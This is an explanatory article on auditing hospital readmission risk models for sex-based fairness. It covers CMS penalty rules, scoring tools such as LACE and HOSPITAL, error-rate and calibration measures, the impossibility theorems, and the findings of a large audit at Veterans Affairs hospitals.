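# Fairness Audits of Hospital Readmission Models: Errors for Women and Men, and the Data Problems Behind Them

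## What does a 30-day readmission model do, and what does a fairness audit compare?

A 30-day readmission model estimates how likely a patient who is about to leave hospital is to be readmitted within 30 days. Hospitals run these models on patient records and give extra support, such as a nurse's phone call or a home visit, to the patients with the highest scores. All of these models make many mistakes. Some patients with low scores are readmitted, and most patients with high scores are not. A fairness audit divides patients into groups, here mainly women and men, and checks whether the mistakes affect one group more than the other.

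### What counts as a readmission

The index admission is the hospital stay whose discharge starts the 30-day count, and a readmission is a new admission within those 30 days. The most influential version of this definition comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* counts unplanned returns to the same or another acute care hospital, whatever the diagnosis. If a woman goes home after treatment for heart failure and is admitted with a broken hip three weeks later, that counts as a readmission. A return for a planned operation generally does not count, as long as the records show that it was planned.

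An admission within the 30 days does not usually start a new 30-day count. According to the Quality Reporting Center, which answers hospitals' questions for CMS, bypass surgery is the only exception among Medicare's readmission measures. CMS also excludes some index stays. Its newest measure, on sepsis, excludes patients who left against medical advice and patients who went to hospice, among others, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a digest of the payment rules by an association of hospital finance staff.

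Many published models predict an outcome close to this but not the same. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* (Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues, 2026) used emergency department records from New York State, but its outcome was a second emergency visit within 30 days, planned or not. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* (Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues, 2026), a study in Oman, counted both emergency visits and unplanned admissions over 90 days. A third of its patients had that outcome. In the United States, the usual 30-day readmission rate after an acute stay is about 15%. Readers can learn little about a model that uses one definition from error rates measured under another.

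### Why hospitals try to predict it

Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.8 million readmissions in the United States in 2018, at about $15,200 each, for a total of $58 billion. Medicare generally pays hospitals one sum per stay, so a hospital receives a second payment when a patient comes back. Since 1 October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has countered this incentive by cutting Medicare's payments to hospitals whose patients return more often than expected.

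CMS bases the cut on six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. For each one, it calculates an excess readmission ratio. It uses a statistical model to predict readmissions from the hospital's own performance and mix of patients, then divides that number by the readmissions expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions than expected. Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of patients who have both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The cut can reach 3% and applies to the base payment for every stay under traditional Medicare that year, not only stays for the six conditions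 and procedures.

The latest penalties took effect on 1 October 2026. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that they apply to 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, up from 78% a year earlier. They are the first to use data on patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. CMS has shortened the measurement period from three years to two, so the 2027 penalties reflect July 2023 to June 2025, according to the hospital association MHA in *CMS Releases FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*. Sepsis readmissions will also count towards penalties from fiscal year 2030, after hospitals have received two years of confidential reports, under the rule that CMS describes in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Maryland's hospitals are exempt from the scheme.

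Most penalties are small. HFMA estimates them at 0.48% of payments across the penalised hospitals. At that rate, a hospital with $50 million of payments would lose $240,000, compared with $1.5 million at the 3% cap. A hospital that wants fewer readmissions cannot send a nurse to every patient, so it can use a risk score to decide who gets one. The scheme does not require hospitals to make predictions about individual patients.

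### From the record to the home visit

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman with heart failure and diabetes arrives through the emergency department, short of breath, and stays five days. Her electronic health record (EHR) shows two other admissions in the past year, two emergency visits in the past six months and a low haemoglobin level. Shortly before discharge, software uses these entries to predict a 24% risk that she will be readmitted within 30 days. The hospital has set its threshold at 18%, so a flag appears beside her name.

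*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a proposed procedure for auditing clinical risk models, describes how hospitals use the risk score. Discharge planners and case managers read it, and a high score leads to an earlier appointment with a primary-care doctor, visits from a home-health nurse, help with medication, and remote monitoring. If the model misses a patient who needs this support, she goes home without it, and an infection or a problem with her tablets may go unnoticed until she returns to the emergency department or dies. A false alarm does less harm per patient, but it uses up nursing time, wears down the coordinators and burdens the patient with follow-up she did not need.

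Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit of a readmission model should look first at missed cases, since a false alarm "only wastes resources". They based this on reasoning and did not measure the consequences of either error. The argument seems weaker where capacity is tight. If a hospital can pay for only 200 home visits, each visit to a patient who would have stayed well takes one from a patient at risk.

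How much a patient is harmed when the model misses them also depends on whether follow-up care works, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* (Sharda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine US studies. In one, at Houston Methodist Hospital, readmissions fell by 48% among high-risk COPD patients after staff paired a risk score with a care plan. In another, a pilot with 175 heart-failure patients in Utah and Idaho, the readmission rate did not change, though 30-day mortality fell.

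### The main kinds of model, and how accurate they are

The simplest models, such as LACE, fit on a card. LACE is named after its four inputs: length of stay, acuity of the admission (emergency or not), comorbidities (other illnesses), and emergency visits in the previous six months. Length of stay is worth up to 7 points, an emergency admission 3, other illnesses up to 5, and emergency visits up to 4. The total ranges from 0 to 19, and hospitals commonly treat 10 or more as high risk. The invented patient gets 4 points for her five-day stay, 3 for arriving as an emergency, 3 for heart failure and diabetes, and 2 for her two emergency visits. Her total is 12, which puts her in the high-risk group.

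The HOSPITAL score has seven inputs, whose initials spell the name:

- haemoglobin at discharge, with a point if it is low
- discharge from an oncology (cancer) service
- sodium at discharge, again with a point if it is low
- any procedure during the stay
- the type of index admission, urgent or planned
- the number of admissions in the past year
- length of stay, with 2 points for five days or more

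The maximum score is 13, and the high-risk band starts at 7. The same patient gets 1 point for her haemoglobin, 1 for an urgent admission, 2 for her earlier admissions and 2 for length of stay, for a total of 6, one point below high risk. The two scores therefore classify her differently, and whether she counts as a missed case depends on which one her hospital uses. Neither score uses the patient's sex, but error rates can still differ between women and men because other entries in the record can carry some of the same information.

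A second family of models applies regression, usually logistic regression, to insurance claims. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of readmission. Because claims are made for billing, they contain diagnosis and procedure codes but no blood results. The full set of codes is often ready only after the patient has gone home, which is too late to arrange care before discharge.

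Newer models use electronic health records (EHRs). Boosted trees combine hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. Both can detect combinations of factors that a simple sum of points misses. Al Wahaibi and colleagues used a fairly typical set of inputs: age, sex, earlier admissions and emergency visits, about a dozen chronic illnesses, drugs, vital signs, and blood tests from haemoglobin to albumin. Emergency visits and admissions in the past 12 months had the strongest link with readmission. Adding data from the hospital stay did not improve the predictions.

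Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For LACE, Ghosh and colleagues cite values of 0.63 to 0.68. In the review by Sharda and colleagues, models on Medicare claims reached 0.60 for heart failure, 0.62 for COPD and 0.64 for hip and knee replacement. On a large national database of hospital stays, a neural network scored higher than regression after a heart attack (0.72 against 0.68), for heart failure (0.64 against 0.60) and for pneumonia (0.68 against 0.63). Tree-based models built on heart-attack patients' EHRs at Vanderbilt University Medical Center scored about 0.70 there, but 0.61 on patients from Dartmouth-Hitchcock, another hospital system.

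Those nine studies date from 2014 to 2023, but newer work still falls in the same range. The best readmission model in the Omani study, published in October 2026, was a plain logistic regression with an AUC of 0.645. Studies of narrower patient groups tend to report higher AUCs. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a pooled AUC of 0.73 across four COPD studies. For patients with diabetes, *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* (2026) reports 0.752 for a neural network, with a confidence interval from 0.681 to 0.816. The highest pooled figure, 0.80, comes from *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2025), which covers patients who had just had a narrowed heart artery opened. Its reviewers rated every included study at high risk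 of bias, so 0.80 is probably too high. For general hospital patients, 0.60 to 0.70 is still the sensible expectation.

### The errors in one thousand patients

A model with an AUC in the 0.60s makes many individual mistakes. For example, suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 110 of them come back within 30 days (a base rate of 11%), and the model flags 222.

| | Came back | Did not come back | Total |
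|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 178 | 222 |
| Not flagged | 66 | 712 | 778 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of readmitted patients whom the model did not flag. Here it is 66 of 110, or 60%. The sensitivity is the share the model did flag, or 40%. An FNR of 60% is not unusually bad. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which a high LACE score identified only about a quarter of the patients who were readmitted, for an FNR near 75%.

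The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of flagged patients among those who stayed out of hospital, here 178 of 890, or 20%. The remaining 80% is the specificity. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who came back, here 44 of 222, or 19.8%. About four out of five flagged patients did not return, but the readmission rate among flagged patients was still nearly twice that of the whole ward.

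Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classified correctly, here 44 plus 712 out of 1,000, or 75.6%. A model that flagged nobody would be 89% accurate without helping any patients, so accuracy alone is close to useless for this task.

Unlike these four measures, the AUC stays the same when the hospital moves its threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Pairing each of the 110 patients who came back with each of the 890 who did not gives 97,900 pairs. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the returning patient has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A model with an AUC of about 0.66 would produce a table like the one above if the scores of returning and non-returning patients each follow a bell curve.

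A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual readmission rates, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% come back. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the model tells patients apart. It is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, with 1 for a readmission and 0 for none, and lower is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a squared difference of 0.49 if readmitted and 0.09 if not. If 11% of patients are readmitted, a model that gives everyone a risk of 11% has a Brier score of 0.098 even though it can't tell any two patients apart, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is good.

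### How an audit proceeds

The auditor first chooses the groups to compare. For women and men, this choice relies on the sex field in the hospital's data, which is a crude measure. The field usually holds F or M, and occasionally "unknown". Someone entered the value at registration from an identity document, an insurance record or the patient's own answer, and the data rarely include which source was used. Many databases label the column "gender", though it seldom records how a person identifies. There is often no separate value for non-binary people. Intersex people, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of female or male, are typically recorded as one of the two. Transgender people may be recorded as either, depending on whether anyone changed the record. Auditors often drop the rows marked "unknown", which excludes those patients from the audit. Auditors also can't tell from the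 field whether a difference between F and M comes from biology, from the care that women and men receive, or from how staff record it.

The audit should next apply the threshold that the hospital uses or plans to use, since a gap at a threshold of 10% may shrink or reverse at 25%. Hospitals often set the threshold by capacity. If nurses can follow up 222 of every 1,000 patients, the hospital sets the threshold so that the model flags 222.

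The auditor then fills in the same table and computes each measure for each group. Suppose the 1,000 patients above are 500 women and 500 men, and 50 of the women and 60 of the men came back. The model flagged 17 of those 50 women and 27 of those 60 men. It also raised false alarms for 81 women and 97 men. The gap in each measure is the women's value minus the men's, in percentage points.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap | Women ÷ men |
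|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 66.0% | 55.0% | +11.0 | 1.200 |
| Sensitivity | 34.0% | 45.0% | −11.0 | 0.756 |
| FPR | 18.0% | 22.0% | −4.0 | 0.816 |
| PPV | 17.3% | 21.8% | −4.4 | 0.797 |
| Accuracy | 77.2% | 74.0% | +3.2 | 1.043 |

The model misses a larger share of readmissions among women than among men, but its accuracy is higher for women because fewer of them are readmitted and fewer get false alarms. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model serves women better.

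Equalized odds, a common standard for error rates, requires every group to have the same FNR and the same FPR. Roy and colleagues measure departures from it as the larger of the two gaps, ignoring the sign, which is 11 points here. They check calibration separately. Within each group, they sort patients into bins by predicted risk, then average the differences between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of patients. If a bin holds 100 women with an average predicted risk of 20% and 14 are readmitted, that bin is 6 points off. A model can be well calibrated and still fail equalized odds, and when base rates differ between groups, it generally cannot satisfy both.

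The last step, judging the gaps, is the least settled. A gap may be due to chance, especially when, as here, one side of the comparison includes 50 women. Finding no gap is no easier to interpret. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor tested the wrong features, or that the group was too small to reveal anything, and the audit's output looks the same in each case.

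As a rule of thumb, many auditors divide one group's value by the other's and pass the model if the ratio lies between 80% and 125%. The lower limit comes from US employment law. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The upper limit is the same rule with the groups swapped, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. Neither limit is based on the harm a missed readmission causes. Drug regulators happen to use the same limits when they compare a generic medicine with the original, but they require the whole confidence interval to fall within them, while fairness audits often check only the ratio.

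The rule can also pass or fail the same model depending on which rate is compared. In the example, the FNR ratio of 1.200 passes and the sensitivity ratio of 0.756 fails, although sensitivity is just 100% minus the FNR and the gap is 11 points either way. The same gap looks larger as a ratio when the rates are small, so an auditor can choose the verdict by choosing which ratio to report. The failure also depends on a single patient. If the model had flagged 18 of the 50 women instead of 17, their sensitivity would be 36%, exactly four-fifths of the men's 45%, and the model would pass.

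## Why can a model that ranks women and men equally well still miss more women?

A model can give every patient exactly the right risk and still miss a much larger share of the women who are readmitted than of the men. This happens when fewer women than men are at high risk and the hospital uses one threshold for everyone. An auditor therefore can't blame the model just because it misses more women. Researchers disagree about whether a gap with this cause is unfair.

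### Perfect risk estimates, unequal errors

Suppose every patient has a readmission risk of either 5% or 25%, and the model predicts it exactly. The hospital flags every patient whose risk is 25%. Of 1,000 men, 400 have a 25% risk and 600 have a 5% risk. Of 1,000 women, 200 have a 25% risk and 800 have a 5% risk.

Among the men, 100 of the 400 flagged patients and 30 of the 600 unflagged patients are readmitted, so the model misses 30 of 130 readmissions. Among the women, 50 of the 200 flagged patients and 40 of the 800 unflagged patients are readmitted, so the model misses 40 of 90. False alarms are more common among men. The model flags 300 of the 870 men who are not readmitted, compared with 150 of the 910 women who are not.

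| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 9.0% | 13.0% | −4.0 |
| FNR | 44.4% | 23.1% | +21.4 |
| FPR | 16.5% | 34.5% | −18.0 |
| PPV | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| AUC | 0.695 | 0.712 | −0.017 |

A woman and a man with the same risk get the same score and the same decision, but the model misses more women because a larger share of them are low-risk. The hospital doesn't flag low-risk patients, and some of them are readmitted. There are four low-risk women for every high-risk woman, so almost half of women's readmissions come from the unflagged group. Among men the ratio is three to two, so the hospital misses a smaller share of their readmissions.

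The mix of patients affects the AUC much less than the FNR. Of the 113,100 pairs of a man who returned and a man who did not, the returning man has the higher score in 57,000 and the two men have the same score in 47,100, which gives an AUC of 0.712. The women's smaller share of high-risk patients lowers their AUC only slightly, to 0.695, but nearly doubles their FNR.

Medical imaging has the same pattern. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested chest X-ray models on five datasets. Women and men had significantly different false positive rates in four of the datasets, but significantly different AUCs in only one. The paper concludes that auditors who find a gap in false positive rates should check the threshold before they question the model.

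### The equation behind the gap

The base rate, the PPV and the two error rates are tied together, so three of them determine the fourth. Take N patients with base rate p. Of these, pN come back, and the model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Each catch comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average. At a PPV of 25%, for instance, that is three false alarms per catch. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N patients who stayed out of hospital gives the false positive rate:

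FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the men above, this is 0.13/0.87 × 3 × 0.769, or 34.5%. Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to study a score for predicting crime, but the identity holds for any yes-or-no flag, including one that a nurse assigns by judgment.

Real base rates differ by sex. Markus reports in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models* that 12.2% of men and 9.8% of women in a Dutch database were readmitted. If a model had a PPV of 20% and an FNR of 40% for both sexes at those base rates, its FPR would have to be 33% for men and 26% for women, whatever algorithm it used.

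A hospital that wanted the women's FPR to be 33% as well would have to let their FNR or PPV change. If it kept the FNR at 40%, the women's PPV would fall to 16%, and a flagged woman would be less likely to be readmitted than a flagged man. If it kept the PPV at 20%, the women's FNR would have to fall to 23%, and the model would have to be more accurate for women than for men.

### Two impossibility results

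Chouldechova's paper came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ and the PPV is equal, the FPR and the FNR cannot both be equal. An exception is a model that raises no false alarms, and no readmission model is close to that.

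Two groups can have different PPVs even when the score is calibrated. The PPVs are equal in the two-band example only because every flagged patient has the same risk. Real scores above a threshold vary, and the group with more patients far above it usually has the higher PPV. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 50%, the PPVs are fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the FNRs are 28.2% and 52.6%.

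Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the women scored at 20%, 20% return, and the same holds for men and for every other score
- balance for the positive class: returning women and returning men have the same average score
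- balance for the negative class: women and men who do not return have the same average score

All three conditions can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. If a model is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group add up to the group's number of readmissions. If p is the group's readmission rate, y is the average score of patients who return, and x is the average score of those who don't, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the model predicts perfectly. In the two-band example, the average score of returning patients is 16.1% for women and 20.4% for men.

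The theorem also has an approximate version, in which a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Other things being equal, the conflict should therefore be milder when the base rates are 9.8% and 12.2% than when they are 39% and 51%. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

Error rates can be equal even when base rates differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) describe one such case in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Suppose the records of readmitted women look just like those of readmitted men, the same is true of patients who are not readmitted, and the model does not use sex. The error rates are then equal, but the scores are not calibrated by sex. The model overestimates risk in the group with the lower base rate.

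### Is the gap unfair?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fairness generally means treating people at equal risk equally, with a threshold that reflects costs and benefits. Suppose follow-up care costs $300 per patient and prevents one in ten readmissions, each costing $15,000. The expected saving is $1,500 times the patient's risk, so the care pays for itself at a risk of 20% or more. The hospital would spend $300 to save $375 at 25% risk, and $300 to save $75 at 5% risk. This calculation does not depend on the patient's sex. To catch as large a share of women as of men in the two-band example, the hospital would have to give follow-up care to some women at 5% risk while denying it to men at the same risk.

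They also argue that error rates are poor evidence about decisions, because the rates depend on patients far from the threshold. Suppose the hospital starts admitting 200 more women at 5% risk, and ten of them come back. The women's FNR rises from 44% to 50%, though the hospital treats every other woman as before. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone, even though the fairness of a threshold depends on how it treats the patients near it.

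A hospital or court could even close a gap in error rates by making its model worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with the Broward County data, using a 25% threshold for the risk of violent crime. They averaged high and low risk scores together for black defendants, which lowered the group's false positive rate. By the time that rate matched the rate for white defendants, the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

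Error rates can differ even between groups with the same base rate. Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, 12 people have coins labelled 75% and 8 have coins labelled 12.5%. In the second, 10 have coins labelled 60% and 10 have coins labelled 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. Someone who predicts heads whenever the label is above 50% will miss 10% of the heads in the first room and 40% in the second. It is hard to see how this procedure could be unfair to anybody because of their room. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates, but accepts that a gap may be evidence of unfairness.

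The argument against this position is that women who will be readmitted are less likely to get follow-up than men who will be. In the two-band hospital, a man who will return has a 77% chance of getting it, while a woman who will return has a 56% chance. If follow-up prevents one in ten of the readmissions it reaches, for women and men alike, it prevents 10 of the men's 130 readmissions (7.7%) and 5 of the women's 90 (5.6%). The intuition behind the balance conditions, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, is that people with the same outcome should receive comparable treatment. A woman who went home without help and ended up back in hospital was harmed whether or not the scores were calibrated. For the same reason, Roy and colleagues want readmission audits to put the missed-case rate first.

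*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020), a law article, makes a more theoretical version of this argument. Hellman argues that equally accurate scores help a decision-maker judge what to believe about a person, but fairness mostly concerns how to act. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In the two-band example, this ratio is 1.49 for men and 0.37 for women, so the hospital's mistakes lean towards unneeded help for men and missed help for women. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice that the model compounds, not as unfair in itself.

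Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They argue that an institution required to equalize its error rates bears the consequences of its own uncertainty, which gives it a reason to collect better data on the group it serves worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel respond that a gap in error rates need not mean worse data. In Broward County, the AUC was slightly higher for black defendants (0.76 against 0.75), even though their false positive rate was much higher.

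The most serious objection to "equal treatment at equal risk" is that hospitals don't know anyone's true risk. The two-band example assumes they do. In practice, risk estimates can be wrong for one group in particular, as Corbett-Davies and Goel accept. The best-known medical case is a US model that used healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had less access to care, so less was spent on them.

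Clinical statisticians currently lean towards checking a model's scores before its error rates. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness measures in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They recommend comparing AUCs and a measure of calibration. They advise caution with gaps in sensitivity and FPR, which auditors should report together, and rate equalized odds "inadvisable" because a single figure that combines the two is hard to interpret. That seems right as advice on finding faults in a model, but it doesn't answer the complaint of the women who were missed, so an audit still has to report the FNR.

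### Telling a base-rate gap from a faulty model

Two faulty models show what an auditor should look for. In the first example, women have the same risks as men, with 400 at 25% and 600 at 5%, but the model scores 200 of the high-risk women at 5%, perhaps because it relies on a sign of illness that is less common in women. The hospital flags the other 200 high-risk women, of whom 50 return, and misses 80 other women who return. The women's FNR is 62%, their FPR is 17% and their PPV is 25%. As with the accurate model, there are more missed cases and fewer false alarms among women than among men.

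The original group of women included 200 with a 25% risk of returning and 800 with a 5% risk. If the model ignored everything in their records and scored each of them at 9%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 9% of them return, but it would flag none of them.

| | Accurate model, fewer high-risk women | Model underrates 200 high-risk women | Model scores every woman at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
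| Women's FNR (men: 23%) | 44% | 62% | 100% |
| Women's calibration | Exact | Of those scored at 5%, 10% return | Exact |
| Women's AUC (men: 0.71) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| FNR gap at matched risk | 0 | +17 points | No men to match |

The last row compares women with men who have been reweighted to have the same mix of predicted risks. In the accurate model, each man at 25% counts as half a man and each man at 5% as one and a third, which gives the men the women's mix of 200 and 800. The men's FNR becomes 40 out of 90, or 44%, the same as the women's, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap. For the model that underestimates women's risk, the same reweighting leaves 17 percentage points of the gap unexplained.

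Pfohl and colleagues developed a general form of this check that reweights the whole population to resemble each group in turn. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, had already proposed comparing matched groups to ease the conflict between equalized odds and equal PPV. In the two-band example, the conflict disappears because the reweighted men have the same FNR, FPR and PPV as the women.

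An auditor needs all three checks because each can mislead on its own. An auditor who checked only calibration would pass the model that scores every woman at 9%. One who matches on predicted risk can also pass a badly fitted model, as Pfohl and colleagues warn, because matching does not test the scores themselves. A small difference in AUC can come entirely from how widely risk varies within each group, as it does in the accurate model.

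Checking calibration by sex is still a sensible place to start, because the same score can correspond to meaningfully different risks for women and men. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time.

These checks can find a fault but can't establish its cause. All three use only the scores, the outcomes and the patients' sex, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no test limited to such data can distinguish between certain fair and unfair explanations. The checks also assume that the outcomes are recorded correctly. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, raised both problems about a study that found unequal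 errors in chest X-ray models. Using a single threshold for groups with different rates of disease could have produced similar error gaps. And if doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, the labels used to count the errors were wrong. Similarly, if a hospital's records capture a smaller share of women's readmissions than of men's, a model fitted to those records could pass every check in the table and still underestimate women's risk.

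## What have audits in large patient cohorts found for women and men?

The largest audits found different patterns of error for women and men. Among US veterans who had surgery, a readmission model missed about 44% of the women who were readmitted and 30% of the men. A Dutch model also missed a larger share of women's readmissions than of men's. At a Boston hospital, one model missed almost the same share of readmissions for women and men. Another model, for the same hospital's intensive-care patients, raised more false alarms for women than for men, the reverse of the pattern among veterans.

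Women's lower readmission rate can account for nearly all of the gap among veterans. Judging by the figures for the first Boston model, women and men there were readmitted about equally often, which would explain why that model shows no gap.

There are few audits to compare. Shih, Wojtusiak and Durbha point out in *Disparities in Hospital Readmissions and Lack of Fairness* that researchers have published many readmission models, but very few of their papers consider differences between groups. They also describe the evidence on gender disparities in readmission itself as contradictory.

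### A large gap at US veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They followed the design of the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator for surgeons and patients. Their model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. It uses information from before the operation, including chronic illnesses, vital signs, the type of procedure and earlier use of care. They trained the model on 70% of the 2013 operations, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the other 20%.

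Their 30-day readmission window starts at the operation rather than at the usual point, discharge. About 60% of the operations were outpatient procedures, so for some of these patients the "readmission" may have been their first night in hospital.

Davis and colleagues set the threshold at a predicted risk of 8.8%, which gave the highest average of sensitivity and specificity across all patients. At that threshold, the model identified 69% of readmissions and wrongly flagged 32% of the patients who were not readmitted. Its AUC was 0.76, which is high for a readmission model.

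The table gives the published gaps in percentage points. The separate values for women and men are approximations calculated from those gaps, the overall results, and women's 7.6% share of the 2013 operations.

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 56% | 70% | −13.8 | −22.2 to −7.3 |
| Specificity | 78% | 67% | +11.4 | +9.7 to +13.1 |
| PPV | 16% | 18% | −2.5 | −5.4 to +0.2 |
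| Accuracy | 77% | 67% | +9.6 | +8.0 to +11.3 |

The same calculation gives about 67 readmissions per 1,000 operations on women and 95 per 1,000 on men. The model missed 29 of the 67 readmissions among women and 28 of the 95 among men. It also raised about 200 false alarms per 1,000 operations on women and 300 per 1,000 on men.

The number of missed patients per 1,000 operations was therefore almost the same for both sexes. The women's false negative rate is higher because their 29 missed cases come out of a smaller number of readmissions. Counting only missed patients would hide this difference. Among patients who were later readmitted, the model flagged 56% of the women and 70% of the men.

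The result of the common 80% rule here depends on which metric is compared. The ratio of the two sensitivities is 0.80, right at the limit, but the ratio of the two false negative rates is about 1.46, well outside it.

The model does not seem to produce the gap by underestimating women's risk. Davis and colleagues found no clear sex difference in AUC (−0.019, interval −0.063 to +0.017) or in calibration. The ratio of observed to predicted readmissions was 0.077 lower for women than for men (interval −0.204 to +0.051). If the model misjudged women's risk at all, it probably overestimated it, which would have led it to flag more women and miss fewer.

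The main weakness is the small number of women. The test set contained about 2,600 operations on women, and only about 175 of those operations led to a readmission, so the interval for the sensitivity gap is wide, from 7 to 22 points. The cohort is also unusual because men account for 91% of the operations over the whole period.

Two companion models predicted other outcomes for the same patients. For pneumonia after surgery, sensitivity was 17.9 points lower for women than for men, with an interval from 34.4 to 1.4 points lower. For death within 30 days, it was 8.6 points higher for women, but the interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher, which is too wide to show whether the model was more sensitive for women or for men. Women had lower rates of all three outcomes.

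### What happened to the veterans' gap over ten years

Davis and colleagues then followed the readmission model every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They kept one copy unchanged from 2013 and used software to maintain another. The software tracked how well the maintained copy's predicted risks matched actual outcomes and raised an alert when the match got worse. After an alert, the software then used a statistical test to select the mildest correction that would help. It could leave the scores alone, shift them all up or down, shift and rescale them, or adjust them along a flexible curve. The software recalibrated the maintained copy six times: twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020.

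The copy from 2013 became less accurate for both sexes. Its specificity fell while its overall sensitivity rose, which suggests that it was flagging too many patients. Trends in the cohort fit this explanation. Recorded heart failure rose from 9.9% of patients in 2013 to 12.3% in the following decade, and kidney failure rose from 11.5% to 14.6%, yet the readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A model fitted to the 2013 relationship between illness and readmission would have given these later patients scores that were too high.

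Accuracy and specificity were already higher for women than for men, who had more false alarms. Both gaps widened in the unmaintained copy of the model.

Recalibration brought these two gaps back to about their original size. Davis and colleagues could no longer detect a trend in the specificity gap (P = 0.56), though some trend in the accuracy gap remained (P = 0.01). Recalibration also restored overall accuracy but lowered sensitivity below its 2013 level, so the recalibrated model missed a larger share of readmissions than the model without recalibration. A hospital most concerned about missed patients might have preferred the old model, despite the clear improvement in accuracy.

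The updates also improved calibration more for men than for women. In later years the calibration gap between them tended to be larger in the maintained copy, although the difference was not statistically significant. Davis and colleagues think a similar pattern in their pneumonia model arose because the data included many more men. The software monitored all patients together, so the timing and type of each correction depended largely on men's results. Each correction applied the same formula to everyone's scores.

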